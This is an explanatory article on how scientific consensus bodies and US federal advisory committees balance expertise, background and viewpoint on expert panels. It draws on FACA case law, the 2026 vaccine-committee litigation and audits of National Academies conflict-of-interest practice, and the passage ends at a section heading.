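# Balance and composition rules for expert panels in scientific consensus bodies

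## What it means to balance an expert panel

Governments often have to act on questions that few officials can judge for themselves, such as how fast the seas will rise or how much radiation a worker can safely absorb. They commonly appoint a group of experts to write a *consensus assessment*, a report in which the group states jointly what the evidence on a question supports. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the international model to 1955, when the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on atomic radiation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988, a similar body for biodiversity in 2012, and a UN panel on artificial intelligence in 2025. In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the federal government, do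 much of this work. A notice in their *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) describes their consensus reports as the position of the institution as well as of the committee that wrote them.

Many more people work on such a report than write it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing team of over 30 people, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the text. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise him. Senior researchers, companies and civil society groups review the draft, and the writers incorporate their comments "where appropriate". According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, a volunteer committee writes each report, and reviewers who are anonymous to the committee check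 the draft. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors. Reviewers and delegates can object, and sometimes delay publication, but the authors draft the text.

### Why a joint text raises the stakes

In a survey, each answer stays separate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, drew on 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see the group's earlier answers and may revise their own. Removing any one expert would change a percentage by less than half a point. A collection of essays is even more transparent, since each author signs one. A joint text doesn't show how many members held a view or who they were. If a committee of 12 agrees on a sentence, an outsider can't tell whether all 12 believed it firmly or seven believed it and five gave way.

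Haixin Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, argues that writing by consensus tends to reduce a report to what every author can accept. Her example is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's fourth assessment. The authors could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add, so they left that contribution out, and the projection fell well below what scientists later observed. Readers also could not find out how many authors expected a larger rise. Some groups hide disagreement knowingly. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, studied a committee that had to set a maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and describes how members' concern for their credibility and authority affected how they weighed presenting a united front against reporting their differences accurately.

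Some bodies let members put disagreement on record. The National Academies, for example, give each committee member the right to issue a dissenting opinion. How much this helps depends on how often members use it, and the one long record to hand shows few dissents. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a consensus programme from 1977 to 2013 that delivered more than 160 reports, and Dang counts three minority reports among them. That could mean the panels mostly agreed. It could also mean that members feared the social consequences of dissenting, or that the likely dissenters never got a seat. One statistician made the last of these claims about a task force of the American Statistical Association, writing in *Thoughts on the American Statistical Association President's Task Force Statement* (2021) that it had "no problem forming a consensus" after leaving out "difficult people".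 This is a single critic with a grievance, but any panel could exclude likely dissenters in this way, and its joint text would not show it.

### Expertise, background and viewpoint

People who call a panel balanced may mean balanced in expertise, background or viewpoint. *Expertise* is the mix of disciplines and skills. *Background* covers members' country, sex, sector and career stage. *Viewpoint* is a member's position on the question the panel will assess, and *viewpoint balance* means choosing members partly by that position. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers their oversight boards, has separate headings for expertise, perspective and background, though "perspective" there is a looser notion than viewpoint. The IPCC's published aims for its author teams cover expertise, gender, region and previous experience, but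 not positions.

An invented case shows how far these can come apart. Suppose a government asks 12 experts whether a chemical in drinking water, compound K, harms children at the current legal limit. Two hundred researchers have published on compound K. Of these, 150 think the limit is safe and 50 think it is too high. The government appoints this panel:

| Balance of | The 12 members | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
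| Expertise | 3 toxicologists, 3 epidemiologists, 3 paediatricians, 3 statisticians | Pass |
| Background | 6 women and 6 men; 3 each from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe; 4 each from universities, government laboratories and companies; 6 early in their careers and 6 senior | Pass |
| Viewpoint | 12 who think the limit is safe, none who think it too high | Fail |

This can happen without anyone rigging the selection. Drawing 12 names at random from the 200 would produce an all-"safe" panel about 3 times in 100, and the chance rises if the organisers ask the first few members to suggest the rest and they suggest people they agree with. Balancing expertise can help by accident. If most of the doubters were epidemiologists, reserving three seats for epidemiologists would probably bring in at least one doubter. But that depends on how opinion varies by discipline, which the organisers may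 not know.

Viewpoint is also the hardest of the three to check. *Is the panel fair?* (2024), a study of the panels that assess research in Italy, says it is easy to test a panel's make-up by gender, age or affiliation, but much more complicated to test it by "scholarly thinking". The study works around this by mapping the intellectual and social connections among the members. The difficulty of checking viewpoint may be part of the reason public descriptions of a panel rely on background. The web page for the *Preliminary Report*, the first from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, introduces the members as independent experts from all five UN regions. A reader can verify that description, but it doesn't show what any of the members thought about AI beforehand.

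### Equal, proportional or merely covered

If the government decides to fix its panel, it still has to choose among at least three targets, each of which implies a different claim about the field.

*Equal balance* gives each main position the same number of seats, however many experts hold it. For compound K, that means six seats each. A reader who knows nothing else will take this to mean that researchers are evenly divided, when they are split three to one. The organisers may only think that the question is open enough for both sides to deserve the same hearing, but readers cannot tell this from the seat numbers.

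*Proportional balance* gives each position seats in proportion to the number of experts who hold it, so here the two positions get nine seats and three. The panel then reflects the split of opinion in the field, which the organisers are claiming to know.

*Coverage* is a weaker standard. It requires at least one member able to argue each serious position, however common that position is. A panel split eleven to one meets it, and so does one split seven to five. The Many Smiles Collaboration, a group of 21 laboratories that tested whether facial expressions influence emotions, came close to this approach. As Dang recounts, it included proponents of the hypothesis, critics and researchers with no strong belief, and it promised to publish any substantial dissent alongside the main paper. No separate dissent was needed in the end, because the main text dealt with the disagreements. But under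 coverage, somebody must still decide which positions count as serious, and a lone dissenter may have good arguments and still lose every dispute over wording.

SciPinion, a company that runs expert panels for sponsors, raises a well-known objection to choosing members by viewpoint. If a field is split 95 to 5, a panel split 50 to 50 reveals nothing about where the field stands. SciPinion has an interest in this argument because it sells panels selected without regard to members' predicted opinions, but the arithmetic holds. In a field of 200 people with that split, 190 hold the majority view and 10 the minority view. A panel with six members from each side includes 60% of the minority and about 3% of the majority, so a minority expert is 19 times as likely to get a place. If the panel's report then treats the two positions as evenly matched, the result is *false balance*, which means presenting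 positions as equally supported when experts or evidence clearly favour one.

False balance is a fault in what a report conveys, and equal seats are only one way to produce it. A panel split six to six could avoid it by stating plainly that most of the field disagrees with half of the members, while a panel split eleven to one could produce it by giving the one member half of the pages. The false-balance objection also has little force against proportional balance, which aims to match the field, or against coverage, which makes no statement about numbers. SciPinion's other complaint, that balancing requires the organisers to know the experts' opinions in advance, applies more widely. Published positions will usually give organisers enough information for coverage, but proportional balance requires much more.

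### In proportion to whom?

Proportional balance is undefined until somebody names a *reference population*, the group of experts whose spread of views the panel is supposed to reflect. For compound K the 200 published researchers were a natural choice, but they are not the only one:

| Reference population | Safe | Too high | Seats out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 researchers who have published on compound K | 150 | 50 | 9 and 3 |
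| 40 epidemiologists who have studied exposed children | 20 | 20 | 6 and 6 |
| 1,000 members of a society of toxicologists | 900 | 100 | 11 and 1 |

Each row is defensible. The epidemiologists know the most relevant data firsthand, and the toxicologists are less likely to have built a career on this one chemical. Whoever chooses the row therefore largely determines who sits on the panel, and can still claim strict proportionality.

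The definition of an expert can affect which views a panel represents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined an expert as someone with at least two years of professional work on AI risk or at least three substantive academic works. Of the 272 participants, 269 met the professional criterion and 231 the academic one. These thresholds are sensible for a survey on AI risk, but they make it harder to qualify for machine-learning researchers who think the risks are too remote to spend two years on. A wider definition would include such researchers, along with many people who have never looked closely at the subject. No definition is neutral, so a body that aims for proportional balance ought at least to publish the one it used.

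### When a known bias is a reason to appoint someone

Appointing bodies manage the apparent conflict between choosing people for their views and choosing impartial people by separating two ideas that people treat as one in everyday speech.

The National Academies use *bias* to mean a view or allegiance that may affect a member's judgement. The member must disclose it and the institution must balance it, but it seldom disqualifies the member. A *conflict of interest* is a current interest, usually financial, that the panel's work could directly affect, and it normally does disqualify the member. Both ideas appear in the Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003). The Academies introduced a new conflict-of-interest policy in September 2021, as the watchdog group POGO (2021) noted, but the distinction remains, and the 2025 policy for oversight boards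 gives an example of each. In the example of bias, a board member who has published an opinion piece against further fuel-efficiency rules must tell the other members before they discuss a study of such rules, and may then take full part. In the example of a conflict of interest, an employee of the contractor that runs a federal programme may not help review the plan for evaluating that programme.

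Whether a member is excluded from a decision or only has to disclose an interest depends on the kind of interest rather than its strength. Under the same policy, a member who owns $20,000 of stock in a company that a decision would directly affect must stay out of that decision, while a member who has spent 30 years defending a theory must disclose that history. The stock may not distort judgement more than the long commitment does. But a financial interest is easier to verify, and excluding everyone with a settled view would often remove the people who know the subject best.

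In the *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, dated January 2026, the co-presidents of the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of academies of science, medicine and engineering, write that a particular view "may be needed in a panel to balance another strongly held view". A known bias can thus be a reason to appoint someone, so the Partnership rejects rigid standards and judges case by case. It sends nominating academies a checklist of four questions. Two concern whether the candidate, or an organisation in which the candidate holds a position, could profit from the panel's conclusions, and one concerns past allegations of misconduct. The remaining question is whether the candidate has ever taken a position that casts doubt on their ability "to accept and respect different views", so a strong opinion is acceptable if the candidate is open to other views.

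Panel members sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts of interest. The statement omits bias because the InterAcademy Partnership considers it too subjective to judge, so the Partnership relies on the nominating academies, which know their candidates best. This leaves a gap in the policy, because each academy sees only its own nominees. Whether one view balances another depends on who else is on the panel, and only the Partnership has that information.

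The NIH consensus conferences took the opposite approach. They used a "court model", in which the panel acted like a jury and was made up of respected people from other fields with no financial or career interest in the topic. Recognised experts presented to the panel, and an outside centre supplied a systematic review of the literature. Under this model, the organisers don't have to balance opinions among the panel members, but someone still has to choose which experts present, which raises the same problem of balance. The model also assumes that outsiders can follow the evidence well enough to judge between specialists.

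Eminent researchers differ widely on the dangers of AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026), while Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, believes that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (CBS News, 2026). Both are leading computer scientists, so a rule requiring expertise would not favor either. An appointing body could fill a 12-seat panel with people who think like LeCun or with people who think like Bengio, and satisfy every requirement on discipline, region and gender either way. The two panels could then write reports of very different tone from the same studies. It is much harder to settle whether appointing bodies should select on viewpoint to prevent this, and whether they could do so without making a minority view look as common as a majority one.

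## What "fairly balanced" means in American law

In the United States, a judge may have to decide whether a panel has the right mix of views. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to control the many committees that advise the executive branch. Most of these committees must announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep records. Their membership must also be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of "the functions to be performed", though the act does not define balance. The balance requirement applies to committees created by Congress, the President or an agency.

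The clause joins two tests with an "and", one on points of view and one on the panel's function. Suppose a federal agency appointed the compound K panel, whose 12 members come from four disciplines and all think the limit is safe. The panel probably suits its function. It fails the points-of-view test if a point of view is a position on the question, but the wording also allows the agency's lawyer to argue that a point of view is the outlook of a discipline or a sector, and that the panel has plenty of both.

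### A looser rule for the National Academies

FACA covers any committee that an agency "establishes" or "utilizes" to get advice. The National Academies set up their own committees and for 25 years treated them as outside the act. Then animal-welfare groups sued over a committee revising the Academies' guide to laboratory animal care, a guide the federal health department relied on. In January 1997, in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala*, a federal appeals court held that the department had "utilized" the committee, so FACA applied. The court drew on a 1989 Supreme Court opinion that cited the Academies as an example of the semi-public bodies Congress meant to cover with the word "utilized".

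The decision threatened the way the Academies worked, because a government officer must attend every FACA committee meeting and may adjourn it. That would have made it hard to present the Academies' reports as independent of the agencies that pay for them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1997. Within weeks, Congress amended the act to exempt the Academies from the general rules and place them under a separate provision, section 15.

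| | Ordinary federal committee | National Academies committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What must be balanced | Points of view and functions | Membership, as suits the functions |
| Who decides what balance means | The appointing agency, with some review by courts | The Academy |
| Strength of the duty | A requirement | "Best efforts" |

The Academies' version also requires a fairly balanced membership, but it lets the Academy determine what balance suits the committee's work, and it does not include the phrase "points of view". In return for this discretion, the Academy must publish the names and short biographies of the people it appoints and let the public comment. It must also try to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any it considers unavoidable. An agency may not use the report if the Academy hasn't followed these steps.

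The text of section 15 would therefore allow an Academy committee on compound K to consist entirely of people who think the limit is safe. To win in court, a critic would have to show that the Academy had not made its best efforts to reach a balance that the Academy itself defines. Section 15 doesn't require the Academies to consider members' views, but in practice they do, under their own procedure, which has since drawn a congressional inquiry.

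### Balanced among whom, and can a judge tell?

Courts have struggled with the missing definition for ordinary committees since at least 1983. In *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, people who depended on federal food programmes challenged a commission that President Reagan created to find savings in government. Its members were almost all senior business executives. The challengers argued that a body likely to recommend cuts to food aid needed a member who represented the recipients.

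They lost, because the courts took the commission's function to be applying private-sector management skills to government, and a group of executives was suited to that. But the appeals court also said that the balance clause was meant to give people directly affected by a committee's work some representation on it, and that such people could sue when an agency ignored the clause. The food-aid recipients could therefore bring their case, but the government's description of the commission's job more or less decided it against them. An agency can justify a narrow membership by defining a committee's function narrowly enough.

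The same appeals court returned to the problem in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989). The committee advised the government on limits for bacteria in food, and its members came from the food industry, government and universities. Consumer groups objected that nobody on it represented consumers. The three judges wrote three opinions:

| Judge | Can a court decide whether the committee is balanced? | Who should win? |
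| --- | --- | --- |
| Friedman | Yes | The government, because the work was technical and the members were suited to it |
| Silberman | No, the act gives judges no usable standard | The government |
| Edwards | Yes | The consumer groups, because food safety affects consumers and they had no advocate |

Only Friedman was in both the majority that would let courts decide and the majority that sided with the government. His opinion gives agencies a lot of discretion, since most expert committees can be described as technical.

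Silberman's objection is hard to answer because there is no natural end to the list of interests a committee might represent. A committee on bacteria in food could need a microbiologist who favours strict limits, one who favours loose limits, a cheese maker, a large meat packer, a small one, a paediatrician and somebody who has nearly died of food poisoning. A judge who chooses among them is making policy. But a judge can recognise some failures without defining the ideal committee, such as a committee on meat inspection that has only meat packers on it.

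Courts remain divided over whether they can judge a committee's balance. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to decide whether trade advisory committees needed a public-health member, for reasons close to Silberman's. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, reached the opposite conclusion in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020). That case challenged a directive that kept scientists with Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants off the agency's committees. The court accepted that an agency can strike many different balances, but held that a court can still review whether the balance is fair given the committee's job.

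Part of the disagreement is about what committee members should represent. In *Fairly Balanced* (2008), the political theorist Mark Brown argued that committees should represent relevant social and professional perspectives rather than interests or fixed opinions. Someone who represents an interest, such as a lobbyist for meat packers, is there to secure an outcome. A perspective is the experience and questions a person brings from a profession or a place in society, and it doesn't commit that person to a conclusion. A nurse and a statistician may notice different problems in the same vaccine trial and still agree about the vaccine.

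On this account, Edwards was right if he wanted someone to ask a consumer's questions, but wrong if he wanted a delegate to bargain for consumers. Brown's reading also suits committees that are supposed to reason together, since members who arrive with instructions can't change their minds. Its weakness is that members with different perspectives can still take similar positions, as with the compound K panel.

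### The Climate Working Group

In early 2026, judges in Massachusetts applied the clause against the federal government in two rulings. The first concerned the Climate Working Group, five researchers whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked in 2025 to review climate science. All five were known for disputing mainstream assessments. They worked in private, and their July 2025 report played down the likely harm from greenhouse gases. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that those gases endanger public health.

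The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under FACA. The government first argued that the act did not cover the group because it had only exchanged facts and information, and that the dispute had ended when Wright dissolved the group in September 2025. It later stopped contesting that the group had failed to meet the act's requirements, including the one on balance, and on 30 January 2026 Judge William Young held that the department had broken the law.

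That concession limits what we can learn from the case about balance. All five members dissented from the main view in the same direction, which is about as clear a failure of viewpoint balance as one could design. But because the government no longer defended the membership, Young didn't have to say what a balanced group would have looked like. It might have had one dissenter among five, or two, or a number based on some count of climate scientists.

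### The vaccine committee

Six weeks later, a court did have to decide a contested case involving the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. Once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts a recommendation, most private insurers and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccine.

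On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members, and two days later he announced the first replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In a preliminary ruling on 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy considered whether the groups were likely to win. His order is an exhibit to Woodward and Zorn's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the government's request for a quick appeal.

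Murphy began with the committee's function, which is to advise on the use of vaccines. He took the qualifications for members from its charter, which calls for people who know immunisation practice and public health, or who have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. He then reviewed the 15 members then serving one by one and found that only six had meaningful experience with vaccines "even under the most generous reading". Two of those six had joined in late February, after the medical groups filed their motion, and he simply assumed that they were qualified.

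For another six, he found no evidence of relevant experience at all. They included a psychiatrist, a paediatric cardiologist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. The remaining three were closer calls:

- Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025.
- Robert Malone had taken part in early research on mRNA, the technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines, in the 1980s and 1990s. Murphy considered that too long ago.
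- Catherine Stein, an epidemiologist, had more than 20 years of research on tuberculosis and infectious diseases and 115 publications. Murphy found nothing to show that this work concerned vaccines.

Murphy said that the record was limited. The government had relied on the short biographies on the committee's website, and he acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more expertise.

Murphy also looked at how Kennedy had chosen the members. Selection had historically taken about two years. The committee's staff would ask some 30 partner organisations and other contacts for candidates, applicants would send letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee would review them. Kennedy named his first group less than four months after taking office, and the department published no call for nominations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.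 Murphy treated the haste as evidence that the department had paid little attention to balance.

He concluded from this that a committee of non-experts could not represent balanced points of view "within the relevant scientific community". He suspended the 13 appointments that the medical groups had challenged and the votes the new committee had taken, including votes to weaken the advice on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccination at birth. He separately suspended a January 2026 decision, made without the committee, that cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

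The government had asked Murphy, if he found an imbalance, to suspend only enough members to correct it. He refused, reasoning that he would then be choosing a committee by veto and that the selection process had tainted the whole group. He therefore also suspended members whose expertise he had not faulted, four of the 13 by his count.

### The appeal

The government appealed to the First Circuit (No. 26-1503), challenging only the suspension of the appointments. Its main arguments would let it win without showing that the committee was balanced. Woodward and Zorn argue that the medical groups lack standing, the legal right to sue, because any harm to doctors comes from the CDC director's decision to adopt a recommendation, not from who sat on the committee. They also argue that an appointment isn't a final decision that a court can review, and that the suspension went further than any injury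 could justify.

Their remaining argument is closer to Silberman's. They say that Murphy reviewed each member's qualifications afresh without identifying the standard he was applying, and that the order would become a "template for judicial credentialing" of committees across the government. They are right that the standard is unsettled, but Murphy's review had more basis than they suggest, since he took his criteria from the committee's charter.

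The argument about final decisions matters beyond vaccines. If nobody can challenge an advisory committee's membership until an official acts on its advice, an unbalanced committee can meet, vote and publish in the meantime. In *Brief of Public Health and Administrative Law Scholars as Amici Curiae*, Pincus, Aviki and White support the medical groups and contend that a flawed membership must at least be open to challenge once the director has approved a recommendation. Such a rule would protect patients from some bad policies but do little about a report that influences the public without any official adopting it.

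At the hearing on 6 October 2026, the judges were sceptical of Murphy's remedy. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointees. The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. Murphy's order doesn't forbid Kennedy from appointing new members, but the government says it has held back because a court might block them too. The suspension was still in force at the hearing. Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al* lists filings up to 22 September 2026 and no ruling on the appeal.

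### Who belongs to the relevant community?

Whatever happens to the remedy, Murphy's phrase offers an answer to the question of "balanced among whom" by naming a reference population. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3% of vaccine researchers and 40% of the public think a vaccine does more harm than good. A committee of 15 that mirrored the public would have six doubters, while one that mirrored the researchers would have at most one. Under this reading of the clause, an official could not fill a scientific committee with members of a small minority and call the result a correction of past bias.

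The medical groups had alleged that most of the new members shared Kennedy's anti-vaccine views, but Murphy decided the case on expertise and procedure. In effect, he tested whether the members belonged to the community, and didn't reach the question of how to divide the seats among the opinions within it. The compound K panel would pass that test easily, because all 12 members are specialists. The Climate Working Group might have passed most of it too, because three of its five members, John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, had made their careers in atmospheric science. To reject that group for its membership, a court would have needed the stronger reading, in which the spread of opinion among climate scientists matters. Young didn't need that reading because of the government's concession.

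Even the weaker reading depends on agreement about who is in the community. Few people would call a transplant surgeon a vaccine expert. Stein is a harder case, since a tuberculosis epidemiologist knows a good deal about how infections spread and how to weigh the evidence, and a definition that covered all infectious disease experts would include her. People who have spent their careers on vaccines are probably more favourable to them than doctors in general, partly because they know the evidence and perhaps partly because of who enters the field. A critic will say that limiting the community to them settles the verdict in advance, and a judge can't refute this by pointing to the definition.

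Murphy avoided some of this difficulty by relying on the charter's list of qualifying fields. But the charter can change. Kennedy signed the current version, and a secretary who wanted different members could first try to widen the list. The government has already removed a similar check. In December 2025, a change to the regulations ended the requirement that agencies write a membership balance plan when they set up or renew a committee.

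ACIP still has such a plan, and Murphy relied on it. It calls for a balance of specialties, such as paediatrics, family medicine and nursing, and of outlooks, such as those of consumers and state and local health departments. These are perspectives in Brown's sense, and a committee with that mix would probably catch problems that 15 vaccine researchers would miss. But the plan doesn't list positions on vaccines, so a secretary could fill every category with qualified people who all agreed about vaccines.

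## How the National Academies choose a committee and handle bias

Section 15 leaves the National Academies to define balance for themselves, so outsiders have to learn what they mean by it from their policies, their forms and the way staff have applied both. The National Academies' *Our Study Process*, which describes the procedure as it stood in 2016, reports that more than 6,000 experts a year serve unpaid on hundreds of committees.

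### From a question to a committee

A study begins with a *statement of task*, the formal set of questions the committee must answer. Staff write it with the sponsor, usually a federal agency, and with members of the Academies' standing boards. The statement also determines which expertise and perspectives the committee needs, so a sponsor can influence the membership before nominations begin.

Suppose the EPA pays for a study of compound K. If the task is to judge whether the current limit harms children, the Academies will look for toxicologists, epidemiologists and paediatricians. If the task is to compare the costs and benefits of a lower limit, they will also want economists and water engineers, who may have different views about regulation. Once the task and budget are final, the sponsor loses control over the study.

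The table below outlines the rest of the process. The National Research Council (NRC) is the Academies' operating arm, and its chair is the president of the National Academy of Sciences.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of task | Staff, board members and the sponsor agree on the questions, length and cost | The executive committee of the NRC's governing board, which often asks for changes and sometimes refuses a study |
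| Suggestions and slate | Staff collect names from many sources, including sponsors, interest groups and the public | Staff, who recommend a slate |
| Provisional committee | Several levels of the institution review the slate | The NRC chair |
| Public comment | The Academies post names and biographies, and anyone may object | Nobody at this step, though staff must look into the objections |
| Disclosure | Members report their interests, ties and public positions | The NRC's executive office and the general counsel, who rule jointly on conflicts of interest |
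| First meeting | Members discuss the committee's balance and one another's biases behind closed doors | Nobody yet, though the discussion can lead to changes |
| Final approval | Staff investigate what the public and the members raised, and propose changes | The NRC chair |

The comment period lasts 20 calendar days, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, and a new one opens if members join later. The Academies use it to judge whether members' points of view are "adequately balanced", which is closer to viewpoint balance than anything section 15 requires. None of the Academies' rules described here sets a ratio or specifies a reference population. A committee on compound K could pass with nine members who think the limit is safe and three who think it is too high, and so could one split six to six.

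Staff compose the slate that senior officials approve or reject, so staff make most of the choices about balance. *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin 2006), an audit for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), found that staff relied on what nominees disclosed and did no background research of their own. Officials said there were too many nominees to check.

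That makes the public an important check, though sometimes a slow one. In 2003 CSPI and two environmental groups objected to a committee on perchlorate, a component of rocket fuel that can harm health, because one member had consulted for organisations that used the chemical. The Academies kept him on, saying his industry work had ended. The next year a group of perchlorate users promoted a report that described trace amounts as harmless. Defence contractors had commissioned the report, and the committee member turned out to have co-written it. The Academies then made him resign.

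Unusually, members discuss their interests and leanings with one another in a closed session at the first meeting. They might be less candid in public, and the discussion lets colleagues take each member's leanings into account when weighing what that member says. Goozner and Maudlin doubted that it achieves much. Members may barely know each other at that point, and a bias may become visible only months later, when the committee drafts its recommendations. The Academies' rules partly allow for this by requiring members to repeat the discussion every year and report new interests as they arise.

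### Why an aerospace employee may serve

The National Academies' 2003 policy explains why the Academies treat bias differently from conflict of interest. Bias covers views that are "largely intellectually motivated" or that come from a person's close association with a group or a point of view. According to the policy, it is often necessary to appoint people with potentially biasing backgrounds and balance them against each other, because a committee without them might not be competent.

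The policy's main example is a broad study of proposed space missions. An employee of an aerospace company may serve on it, even though the company has a general business interest in space. The Academies would treat her job as a possible source of bias and consider it when choosing the other members. They might add an astronomer who prefers cheap telescopes to crewed missions, or someone who thinks the whole programme costs too much.

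Now suppose the Academies ask the same person to help choose between two lander designs, one of which her employer builds. Her salary and opinions are the same, but the committee's answer could now directly win or lose her employer a contract, so she has a conflict of interest. According to an appendix to the policy, a general scientific study seldom raises conflicts, but a study of whether to fund telescope A or telescope B needs careful checking. Whether an interest counts as a bias or a conflict therefore depends on the statement of task as much as on the person.

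Decisions about bias are left almost entirely to discretion, while the conflict rules deliberately leave little room for it. If staff find that a member has a conflict, she can't serve, even if she is honest or so wealthy that the money wouldn't matter to her. The only exception is when the executive office and the general counsel declare the conflict *unavoidable*, for example because they can't find anyone comparable without one. The Academies must then publish the conflict promptly.

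Public statements usually fall on the bias side. A scientist may have taken a fixed position in testimony, speeches, interviews or books and still be eligible. The policy has three exceptions:

- If she is currently president of a professional society that holds the same fixed position, she may have a conflict of interest, because she has a duty to the society as well as an opinion.
- If the main purpose of the study is to evaluate her own work, she has a conflict and may only supply information.
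- If she is "totally committed" to one view and unwilling to consider contrary evidence, or others reasonably perceive her to be unwilling, the bias is bad enough to exclude her.

The last of these is hard to apply. Suppose two epidemiologists have each testified that the limit for compound K is too high, but only one would change her mind if a large new study found no harm. Their published records may look identical, so the Academies have to infer open-mindedness from tone, reputation and perhaps a conversation. The words "reasonably perceived" also allow objections based on appearances.

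Balancing points of view is also in tension with the Academies' insistence that members represent only themselves. Under the policy, a study may need an "industrial" or an "environmental" perspective without needing a delegate from either camp. An aerospace employee, for example, is there because she knows what a launch costs. She may decide that her industry's favourite mission is a waste of money, and her employer has no right to instruct her otherwise. This approach is sensible, and much the same as Mark Brown's distinction between perspectives and interests. But outsiders can't observe how independently a member behaves in a closed meeting, and audits of the Academies have mostly counted who pays the members, which outsiders can observe.

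### Three audits

Goozner and Maudlin's audit is the largest of the three. CSPI examined 320 people on 21 committees over about three years. It didn't choose the committees at random, and most dealt with regulation that affects health or the environment, where industry ties are likely to be more common than in astronomy, for example. The researchers searched public sources because the Academies keep the disclosure forms confidential.

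In this count, a direct conflict meant a financial tie within the past five years to a company or industry group with a stake in the study. Of the 320 people, 56 (18%) had one. The Academies had disclosed fewer than half of these ties to the public.

CSPI also tried to measure which way members leaned, using their employment, long-term funding, writings, think-tank membership and court testimony. It classed 66 people as leaning towards industry and nine towards environmental or public-interest groups. On at least nine of the 21 committees, a significant number of people with extensive industry ties had no counterpart on the other side. Nine of the 19 members of a committee on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, had extensive industry ties, and no member was closely aligned with an environmental group.

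The ratio of 66 to nine is hard to interpret. CSPI detected no lean in the other 245 people. Nobody knows the ratio among all the experts the Academies could have appointed, but it was probably lopsided too, since far more scientists take research money from companies than work for environmental groups. A financial tie is also a poor guide to a scientist's position on a particular question. Goozner and Maudlin agree that grants and speaking fees do not by themselves show bias, but they assume bias in people with a long history of working for either side.

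They proposed that no committee have more than three scientists with extensive industry ties, and that at least as many members oriented towards public health offset them. A committee of 12 could then have three of each and six others. This rule would stop industry from dominating a committee, and it is easy to check. But it balances affiliations rather than views, so a committee of 12 people who all think compound K is safe could satisfy it.

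In replying to CSPI, the Academies relied on the narrower definition of a conflict in their 2003 policy, which covered only current interests that the study could directly affect. One committee chair was a scientific adviser to the biotechnology company Genentech while he led work on guidelines for stem-cell research. Staff said that the committee's questions were about bioethics and would affect no company more than another. A member of a committee on the risks and benefits of seafood had worked on a study of the same subject with money from the fishing industry. The Academies' executive director said that the member had finished and submitted the study before joining. CSPI thought the policy was too weak, so the two sides could disagree about whether there was a problem without disputing most of the facts.

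A later audit, by Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab, covered only the committee that wrote a report on genetically engineered crops. They found what they considered reportable financial conflicts of interest among six of its 20 members. None appeared in the report, according to BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims*. Critics had made similar complaints about a report on pain relief.

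In May 2017 the Academies announced a review of their 2003 conflict-of-interest policy and immediately began publishing members' conflicts of interest in the reports themselves, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. James Hinchman, an official at the Academies, told The Chronicle of Higher Education that the idea had "gained more and more traction" over the previous couple of years.

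The third audit examined a February 2021 report on drug companies that sell cancer drugs and other medicines in oversized vials. Patients and insurers pay for the full vial, and clinics throw some of the medicine away. Congress had requested the $1.2 million study, and the committee advised Congress not to make companies give refunds for the waste. The watchdog group POGO found that the report left out current or past financial ties between drug companies and at least seven of the 14 committee members. The Academies had declared unavoidable conflicts for two more, so at least nine members had some tie to the industry.

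One of the seven was working as an expert witness for the drug maker Merck, at $875 an hour, while he sat on the committee. The lawsuit was about something else, but POGO noted that Merck also sells drugs in oversized doses. The 2003 policy already listed expert-witness work among the interests that staff should examine, so the problem in his case may have been how staff applied it.

Critics conducted all three audits, and they defined conflict more broadly than the Academies did. None of the audits tested whether ties to industry changed a committee's conclusions, and Goozner and Maudlin say they did not evaluate the quality of any report. The audits do show that the Academies repeatedly failed to give readers information that many would have wanted.

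### The rules since 2021

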